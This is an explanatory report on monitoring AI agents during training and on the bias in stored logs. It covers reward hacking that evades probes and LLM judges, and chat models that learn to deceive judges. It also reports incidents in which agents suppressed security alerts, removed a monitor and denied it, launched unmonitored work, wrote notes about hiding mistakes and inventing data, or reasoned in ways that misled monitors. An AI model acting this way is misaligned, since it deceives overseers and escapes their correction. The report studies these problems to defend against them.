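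A more specialised probe did much better. Wong and colleagues trained it on hacks from three unmonitored coding runs, and it classified 93.5% of test cases correctly. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, none ended in hacking. The penalty also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds. But in the new runs the probe became less reliable as a check on the model's behaviour. On its scale from 0 to 1, it scored the trained model about 0.32 lower than the original model for the same responses.

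The choice of detector can make a large difference. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, compares its own detector with several alternative penalties. Under one alternative, 46% of the attempts that passed in the later part of training were cheats, compared with 1.5% under the study's own method. By then, the alternative detector tended to rank cheats as less suspicious than honest solutions, though its accuracy varied a great deal between runs. Penalties can therefore work, but both detectors had looked promising beforehand, and a developer who knew only that couldn't have predicted which one would succeed.

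### Stronger judges and judges held in reserve

Wong and colleagues also tried DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 as judges on the coding tasks. These three and Qwen3-235B did about equally well on stored examples, but during training the more capable judges lost less accuracy and allowed less hacking. With the loophole closed, models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. Letting the judge reason before answering isn't a dependable remedy, since it improved Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

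Wong and colleagues' most worrying result concerns judges that were not used in training. In three runs where the agent trained against Qwen3-235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The researchers then gave the same agents' work to the other three judges.

| Judge | Role | Fall in accuracy (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Set the penalty | 43 | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | 34 | 19 to 50 |
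| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | 33 | 14 to 51 |
| GLM 5.1 | Held out | 30 | 12 to 48 |

The held-out judges lost 70% to 80% as much accuracy as the judge the agent had trained against. Keeping an evaluator's verdicts out of training therefore doesn't make the evaluator independent, because different language models can share the same weaknesses. These four judges also used the same prompt, which may have made them more alike.

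Some of the fall in accuracy may come from a change in the mix of cases, because hacks are more common at the end of a failed run than in a typical test set. Suppose a judge catches 60% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. It is right 81% of the time when 40% of attempts are hacks, but only 64% of the time when 90% are. Measuring recall separately on old and new hacks would show how much of the fall came from the judge catching a smaller share of the new ones. The intervals are also wide because there were only three runs.

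Even so, the result should lead developers to choose a held-out evaluator that relies on evidence other than the transcript, such as a hidden test, a database record or an inspection of the files the agent produced. Another language model reading the same transcript is a weak choice. In these experiments, the researchers knew the judges had failed only because a program checked which solutions worked.

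### Dropping flagged attempts

A developer can also drop flagged attempts from training without penalising them. A possible drawback, based on the earlier worked example for RL, is that cheats the monitor misses still earn full reward. Wong and colleagues tested this by comparing the approach with both a fixed penalty per flag and a penalty that grew with the monitor's score.

Dropping did not distort the probe's readings, but runs still ended in hacking because the probe had missed some kinds of hack from the start. With the judge, dropping brought no benefit. Under the heaviest penalties, which grew with the score and had twice the weight of the reward for correct work, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

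Across the setups, hacking was less common when the monitor made up a larger share of the reward (a correlation of −0.65). For probes, a larger share was also associated with more distorted readings, though this correlation was much weaker (0.24 in magnitude). Developers should probably drop flagged attempts if they want to keep a probe trustworthy, and penalise them if they mainly want to suppress a known hack. Neither option worked reliably with a poor monitor.

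Dropping flagged responses looks better in filtered fine-tuning. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called GRIFT, which sorts responses into two groups by how training on each would change the model's weights, rather than by what they say. A strong language model then inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the hacks. On coding problems, GRIFT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 80%, compared with about 10% for a language model that read the reasoning.

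Models fine-tuned on attempts chosen with GRIFT hacked less and did better on the real task. Filtered fine-tuning usually involves far fewer rounds than RL has updates, so the agent has less opportunity to adapt to the filter. GRIFT became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because its sorting method tends to produce groups of similar size, so it is most useful early, before hacks dominate the log.

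### Designs that reduced the hacking

Wong and colleagues used the lessons from coding to redesign the monitoring in the other two environments. They lowered the threshold so that the monitors caught more hacks, replaced some hard tasks with easier ones, and switched to a stronger judge. For probes, they dropped flagged attempts rather than penalising them.

Easier tasks help because they raise $s$ in the inequality, so honest work earns more reward. In the coding environment, all the unmonitored runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on easy problems, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the easy runs to check whether easier problems had only delayed the hacking, and found little change.

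The next table gives the change in the hacking rate compared with no monitoring, in percentage points.

| Monitor | Medical chat | Biography writing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | No reduction | No reduction |
| Redesigned probe | −22.4 | −9 |
| Plain judge | Some reduction | No reduction |
| Redesigned judge | −23.2 | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both redesigned monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Medical accuracy did not fall with the judge, but fell by 1.2 points with the probe. This is the study's best evidence that penalising or dropping flagged work can remove the behaviour itself, because the hacking rate was measured against reference answers rather than the monitor's flags.

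But the lower threshold also caused many more false alarms. The medical probe's recall rose from 18% to 75%, while its false positive rate rose from 10% to 48%. The developer would discard nearly half of the acceptable answers. That is tolerable when the model can quickly write more, but it wastes a lot of work when each attempt takes an agent an hour.

The biography result is less complete than a drop of 86.2 points suggests. A biography counted as a hack only if it scored above 0.70 for detail and below 0.20 for accuracy. With the redesigned judge, the average detail score fell from 0.96 to 0.40, so very few biographies could meet that definition. The share of claims that a checker could confirm from Wikipedia rose from 11% to 32%, but a model trained without the loophole reached 49%. Most of the padding had gone, and the biographies were still less accurate than they should have been.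 (The checker saw only the start of each Wikipedia article, so some unconfirmed claims were probably true.)

The redesigns also relied on knowing what the hack looked like, because Wong and colleagues set the thresholds using labelled examples from each environment. A developer facing an unknown hack would have to set them another way, such as from the number of flags in the first few steps of training, before hacking begins.

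### When a stronger model supplies the labels

In most of the experiments so far, a program or reference answer could establish whether the agent had cheated. For open-ended tasks, developers often use a stronger model as the reference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to an agent trained that way. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 on a wide range of requests. Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores, then used the smaller judges' scores as the reward for training chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The reference judge then scored the chat models' answers to new requests.

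Some of the small judges gave a score directly. Others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. In the next table, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the trained chat models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
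| 8B, reasoning not learned from the reference | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Every chat model in the table ended up with nearly the highest possible score from the small judge it had trained against. In the first three rows, the reference judge's scores showed that the small judges had overrated the chat models. As in the work by Wong and colleagues, a judge's agreement with the reference on stored examples was a poor predictor of how good the resulting chat model would be. The 14B judge with written criteria agreed with the reference most, but training against it still produced a bad chat model.

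The apparent success in the last two rows is misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The model had consistently learned to win high scores by deceiving judges instead of doing what users asked. The reference judge scored those answers highly, and several attempts to correct its prompt didn't fix the problem.

An outside test also failed. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the same small model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another version, trained by comparing pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both. The chat models built on Qwen scored lower, so the effect depends partly on the starting model.

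The small judges that imitated the reference judge's reasoning probably copied its weaknesses too, so an agent that learned to deceive them could also deceive the reference. If so, the more closely a small judge copies the reference, the less useful the reference is as a check. Copying doesn't explain GPT-4.1's high scores, since GPT-4.1 supplied none of the labels, but weaknesses shared among language models would explain them. In this study, all the judges missed the deception, and people found it by reading the answers.

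### Retraining the evaluator alongside the agent

If a monitor loses accuracy because the agent has changed, a developer can retrain it on the agent's latest work. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this kind of retraining with reward models. In each of four rounds, the current chat model wrote new answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger "gold" model, used in place of human reviewers, labelled the better answer in each pair. They trained a new reward model on these labels, then trained the chat model to score highly on it.

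After one round, training the chat model hard eventually drove its gold score below zero while the reward model still scored it highly. By the fourth round, the gap between the two scores was much narrower and the gold score stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained with every method tested.

Two choices made a large difference. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones, presumably because an evaluator trained only on recent mistakes can forget older ones. Restarting the chat model from its original weights each round was the most reliable option. Models that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from what they had already learned, even when the reward model had improved.

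Four rounds may be too few for a fast RL run. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every step while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. A simple program picks one of the model's solutions that it judges correct. It rejects many correct solutions because it can't read their format, but 96% of the solutions it accepts are right. Another model then alters the chosen solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the original higher. The trained model's accuracy on a standard maths test fell from 58% to below 52% during training with a fixed reward model, but stayed at about 58% with the updated one.

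In both studies the new labels came from something other than the evaluator being retrained, so it wasn't simply reinforcing its own mistakes.

For agents, the main difficulty is getting outside labels fast enough. Working at the rate of Counsel's reviewers, people would need more than 330 hours per round to label 1,000 new customer-service trajectories, while Cursor updates its coding agent about every five hours. Retraining the monitor frequently is realistic mainly where a test can supply the labels. Elsewhere, a developer would have to train the agent more slowly or accept a monitor that is always somewhat out of date.

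### What small models can show about frontier training

Wolf and colleagues' chat model had 410 million parameters, and most of the other models had between 1.5 and 8 billion. These experiments are good evidence that a low flag rate doesn't prove good conduct, and that a monitor's accuracy before training doesn't prove it will stay accurate during training. One clear counterexample is enough for either point, whatever the size of the model. The rates themselves are unlikely to carry over to frontier models. A redesigned judge cut hacking by 86 points in biographies written by Qwen3-4B, but this is not a reason to expect the same reduction in a frontier run.

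It is also unclear whether the problem gets better or worse with scale. A more capable agent can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less reason to hack and the demands on the monitor are lower. But it can also find more ways to hack, including some its developers haven't thought of, whereas each environment in these studies had one known loophole. Monitoring was also easier in the small experiments. Qwen3-235B has nearly sixty times as many parameters as the agent it judged, while Anthropic's monitors for internal use are weaker than the models they check.

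Short runs may also miss problems. The chat models that Liu and colleagues trained improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores from the reference judge rose sharply. Wong and colleagues stopped most runs at 400 steps, and Zhou and Tao stopped at 120.

Public evidence from large training runs is thin. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two large models from Xiaomi, describes a grader that sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. Before training, the developers had used agents to find loopholes in the tasks and repaired them, so the low figure may partly reflect cleaner tasks. The figure also counts only confirmed hacks, so the true rate could be much higher if the grader missed most hacks.

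A frontier developer could check whether the monitor's recall falls during training by adding a few tasks with planted loopholes, where a program can detect whether the agent exploited them. Comparing the hacks the program detects with those the monitor flags as training proceeds would reveal a fall in recall, at least for those kinds of hack. The developer would need to exclude attempts at these tasks from the training updates so that the agent didn't learn to hack from them.

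## Are the stored records a fair and trustworthy sample?

A task with a planted loophole tests how well a monitor catches one known kind of hack. For everything else, developers depend on logs of ordinary work, which are far from a random sample. People mostly read the cases the monitor flagged, so its past verdicts largely determine which of its mistakes people can correct.

### What a review of flags leaves out

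Statisticians call it the selective-labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. The usual example is bail, where a court can observe whether defendants return for trial only among those it releases.

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, 1% of them bad, and a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate checks them all.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
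| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |

If people review all 5,750 flags, they confirm 800 bad actions and clear 4,950 good ones, but they find none of the 200 bad actions that the monitor missed. The monitor's recall on the reviewed cases is therefore 100%, while its recall on all bad actions is only 80%.

Every correction in these labels changes a "bad" verdict to "good", so an evaluator retrained on them will probably flag less. Again, the drop in flags alone won't show whether the evaluator has become more accurate or is missing more bad work.

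Now suppose the reviewers also read a random 5% of the unflagged actions, or about 4,700. They should find about ten bad ones. Counsel's reviewers needed about four minutes per flag, and at that rate the reading would take more than 300 hours. That is a lot of work to find ten cases, but without them the developer has no sign that the other 190 bad actions exist.

### From ten cases to an estimate

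To estimate the total, the developer counts each reviewed action as many times as the number of actions it stands for. If action $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of review, and $y_i$ is 1 for a bad action and 0 for a good one, the estimated number of bad actions is

$$\hat{B} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $S$ is the set of reviewed actions. Reviewers read every flag, so each flagged action counts once. Each unflagged action had a probability of 0.05 and counts 20 times. The estimate is $800 + 10 \times 20 = 1{,}000$ bad actions, which gives the monitor's true recall of 80%.

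The method works only if every action had some chance of review. It also requires storing each action's probability of review with its record, because that probability may be impossible to reconstruct once the sampling rule changes.

Ten cases give a rough estimate at best. With a count of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 4.8 to 18.4. Multiplying by 20 gives between 96 and 368 missed actions, so the monitor's recall could be anywhere from 68% to 89%. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many reviews.

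Reviewers' mistakes can distort the estimate of missed cases more than chance does. If reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of good actions bad, they will report about 34 bad actions in the unflagged sample instead of ten, and the estimate will rise from 200 to roughly 670. A second person can recheck the 34 cases in a little over two hours.

Reviewers can use the monitor's raw scores to get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged actions scored just below the threshold and contain 150 of the 200 missed cases. Reviewers could read 2,000 of those and 2,700 of the rest, the same total as before. The standard error of the estimate would fall from about 62 missed cases to about 46. But each missed case found far from the threshold would then count 31 times, so finding one more or one fewer would noticeably change the estimate. It would still be a mistake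 to stop sampling actions far from the threshold, because an evaluator's confident errors end up among them.

The developer can use the same weights in training by minimising $\sum_{i \in S} \ell_i / \pi_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the evaluator's loss on case $i$. The ten missed actions then count as 200. This restores the right proportions, but ten examples can't cover every kind of case the evaluator misses, and a large model may memorise them. Capping the weights makes training more stable but introduces some bias.

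### How much the laboratories sample

OpenAI takes a sample of this kind, a random 5% of what its activation probes don't flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still testing whether the probes catch unknown kinds of misalignment. A model reviews the sample, so any bad cases it fails to recognise are left out of the estimate of how many the probes missed. If the sample contains ten bad cases, multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 200. If the model recognises only 70% of them, it counts seven and the estimate falls to 140.

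Frontier RL runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes, so they have no 5% sample to correct for. Someone still has to find out what the reviewing model misses, though, and OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its tests of the system.

Anthropic reviews part of its traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, according to the company's August risk report as cited by Diario TI (2026). Diario TI adds that the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations happened in that part of the traffic. If the sampling is random, an incident confined to one record has a 0.2% chance of being reviewed, and one that left traces in 50 records would still escape review about 90% of the time.

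The two percentages aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's applies to traffic left over after a screen that over-flags, while part of Anthropic's traffic gets no review beyond the sample. A low rate can still be enough to measure a common habit, because precision depends on how many cases the sample contains. A 0.2% sample of ten million records has 20,000 records, and a habit that appears in 1% of them would turn up about 200 times. But if a serious event appears in a single record, there is only a 0.2% chance that anyone reads it.

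On a smaller log, a 0.2% sampling rate can be too low to find even common faults. In the example with 100,000 actions, the sample would contain about 190 of the unflagged ones, and two times out of three it would include no bad actions. A developer who found none could conclude only that the monitor had missed fewer than about 1,500 bad actions.

Some traffic never reaches a monitor. METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026, according to Diario TI. Google DeepMind's plan for controlling its agents, summarised in the same article, treats coverage as a separate measure from the ability to detect misconduct. That is sensible because the two multiply. A monitor with 80% recall that reads 90% of the traffic flags 72% of the misconduct, if misconduct is as common in the unread traffic as in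 the rest.

Monitored actions often aren't a representative sample of all actions. If 90% of actions are monitored, and 1% of those are bad compared with 5% of the unmonitored ones, the true rate is 1.4%, and the log understates it by almost a third. OpenAI has extended its coverage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says it monitors frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

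But OpenAI's monitoring outside the company produces fewer human labels. NDTV Profit reports that this monitoring doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. The cases its staff have checked therefore come disproportionately from its own employees' work, which OpenAI warns reflects its researchers' habits and may not represent other settings. Those cases would give an evaluator many examples of research code to learn from, but fewer of other work, such as insurance claims.

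### Actions that a monitor stopped

When a monitor blocks a good action, no later event in the log can reveal the mistake, because the action never ran, whereas a bad action it misses may have consequences that expose the error later. If the monitor in the example blocked everything it flagged, a developer who labeled every blocked action as bad would get 86% of those labels wrong.

Reviewers can still read the blocked action and judge its probable effect, but they have more difficulty judging what the agent would have done next. The agent might have noticed the problem and undone the action, or asked the user. OpenAI acknowledges that blocking safeguards limit what it can learn about how its models would act without them.

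Developers can learn what some blocked actions would have done by running them in a copy of the environment, if the log holds enough to rebuild one. They can also look at allowed actions with similar scores. If nearly all the actions that scored just above AgentMonitor's cut-off of 68 turned out to be harmless, those just below it probably would have been too, though this inference doesn't extend to an action that scored 10.

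For actions that are easy to undo, the monitor could let through a small random share of those it would otherwise block and record the probability of doing so, which would allow the same weighting as before. This is too dangerous for an action that might delete a customer's database, so labels for the most serious conduct will always depend on human judgment or simulation.

Blocks also affect agents trained on the log. If an agent tries something forbidden, gets blocked, and then finishes the task properly, filtered fine-tuning reinforces the forbidden attempt along with the recovery. The developer can avoid this by keeping the blocked step in the agent's context but excluding it from the training objective.

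### Records of older agents and of tests

Even a complete log describes only the agents that were running at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges trained on one generation of models assess another, using about 40,000 competition-style maths problems with known answers. Four weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, represented the older generation, and five stronger ones, which solved 42% to 50%, represented the newer.

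Each test case paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. Singh and colleagues trained each of three judge models with each of three methods, which gave nine judges for each generation of answers. The table shows the range across the nine, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on older answers: newer answers against older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
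| On newer answers: judge trained on newer answers against one trained on older | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| On older answers: judge trained on newer answers against one trained on older | −3.3 to +2.1 |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. Most of the difference seems to come from the mismatch between training and test answers, since eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did better on those than on older ones. Newer answers might also be harder to judge, because a strong model's mistakes tend to look more plausible. Retraining helped in every case, and the retrained judges lost little on older answers.

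A developer can update an existing judge instead of training a new one. Singh and colleagues also tested this with one training method, taking three judges trained on older answers and training them further on newer ones. On newer answers, two of them scored within a point of a judge trained only on newer answers, and the third scored 3.3 points lower.

New tasks reduced the judge's accuracy more than new models did. Even when the answers came from the same generation of models as the training data, accuracy was lower on problems that were not in its training data in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. This supports splitting logs by task before testing an evaluator. It also means a log goes out of date when users start asking for different things, even if the agent stays the same.

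The "older" and "newer" labels in this experiment reflect the models' strength more than their age. One of the weaker models, Ministral-8B, came out in October 2024, a month after two of the stronger ones. The experiment also used single answers to maths problems. Gaining a new tool changes more about an agent than the quality of its answers, so I expect judges of long trajectories to become outdated sooner, but this study can't confirm that.

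Records of tests can differ from records of real work by the same agent. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about how they are being assessed, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising because one would expect models to behave best when they suspect a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking models. But a developer who trained an evaluator only on test logs would start with a wrong estimate of how often agents ignore warnings in real use.

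### Planted text and altered records

Some records may be false as well as incomplete, because outsiders can write part of the log. An agent's context includes web pages, emails and files from strangers, and a deployed agent's users can rate its work. If the developer trains on the log, that material becomes training data.

A small number of planted records may be enough to corrupt a model trained on them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden behaviour. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. Ratings are also open to abuse. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues showed that one user, using only prompts and approval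 buttons, could change what a model told other people after its next round of preference training. Neither study used agent logs, but both give reason to doubt that a large archive makes a few bad records harmless.

Agents can also affect the record. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two incidents during internal coding tasks in October 2026. On 3 October, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed automatic security alerts after deciding that an instruction not to send Slack messages applied to them. Three days later, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying existing code, then wrongly denied removing it.

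The incidents would damage a training set in different ways. In the Sol case, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the monitor kept recording its findings but no one received an alert. Someone can still review those verdicts. In the Astra case, work that ran without the monitor has no verdicts to review. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent stayed monitored but launched other work with monitoring switched off.

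Sampling weights can't correct for such a gap, because the missing records had no chance of being reviewed. The records are also missing for a reason connected with the agent's behaviour, so the monitored work is a poor guide to the unmonitored work. This is true whatever caused the behaviour. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring or just fail to understand why it matters.

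Astra's denial shows that an agent's report on its own work can't be taken as fact. An agent's private notes can be unreliable too. Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its development, wrote hidden notes telling itself to conceal mistakes from users and make up missing data. If the log had kept only the text that users saw, the invented data could have passed for an ordinary successful answer. Keeping the notes let OpenAI find the problem, but fine-tuning on them would teach the next agent to write similar notes.

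An agent's writing can change the verdict stored beside it. Diario TI reports that in one incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. The model's reasoning probably justified its actions well enough to mislead the monitor. Anyone training on these verdicts should therefore prefer those made without the reasoning, or at least have people check the cases where verdicts made with and without it disagree.

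The basic defence is to store logs on a separate system where agents can add records but can't change or delete them. Recording should happen outside the agent's own software, for instance where its tool calls pass to other systems. A developer can compare the log with independent evidence, such as network traffic or the bill for computing time. A job that appears on the bill but not in the log needs an explanation before anyone trains on that week's data.

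Help Net Security reports that OpenAI updated its automatic reviewer for Codex to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. The company also plans to require a documented safety case for the monitoring of each type of workload, and to shut down workloads that fall short. Its decision to train frontier models without live internet access should, as a side effect, keep agents from reading text that outsiders plant on web pages.

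Secure storage protects false records as well as true ones, so developers also need to record each text's provenance, meaning who wrote it and how it got there. They can then limit how many training examples any one user or website contributes, and remove a source's contributions if it turns out to be hostile. Before training, people should read a random sample of the selected examples, along with examples from any source whose share has suddenly grown. A random sample will probably miss a rare planted example, so developers should also test the trained model before it replaces the old one.

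### Consent, retention and contracts

Even a trustworthy record may not be available for training. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for unknown faults by finding conversations in which users become less satisfied, then having a reasoning model work out what went wrong. OpenAI includes only conversations from users whose settings allow this use. The method finds faults that people notice and dislike, so it is much less likely to find flattery, which users tend to enjoy, or a false assurance like Astra's that the user believed.

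Requiring consent also biases the sample. People who handle medical records or trade secrets have more reason to refuse, so their tasks will be scarce in the training data. Weighting can correct for a group that consents less often, but if a group never consents, there are no records to weight.

Retention periods can make stored records less representative. Under the consumer terms that Anthropic announced in August 2025, users choose whether the company may train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. Those terms don't cover its business customers. After a year, an archive built under such rules consists almost entirely of sessions from consumers who agreed.

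Thirty days can also be too short to discover a problem. One of Anthropic's agents sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the company noticed 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Diario TI. A log deleted after 30 days would have been gone for six weeks by then.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, but most coding assistants are in neither group.

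Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The article also calls for measures against tampering with training data. It is less clear whether the article covers a developer who retrains an evaluator from stored logs every few months, because the released system doesn't learn between updates. The duty to keep logs doesn't give permission to train on them. If they contain personal data, training on them needs its own basis in data protection law.

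Contracts can forbid training on records that the law would allow. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have long barred customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. In an agent log, those outputs include the agent's steps and, if a commercial model did the judging, the verdicts and reasons too. A company that runs its agents on a commercial model may therefore own a large archive it can't use to train a replacement, and it should get legal advice on whether an in-house monitor counts as a competing model. It can usually still use its own task descriptions and test results, and have an open-weight agent attempt the same tasks to produce trajectories it can train on.
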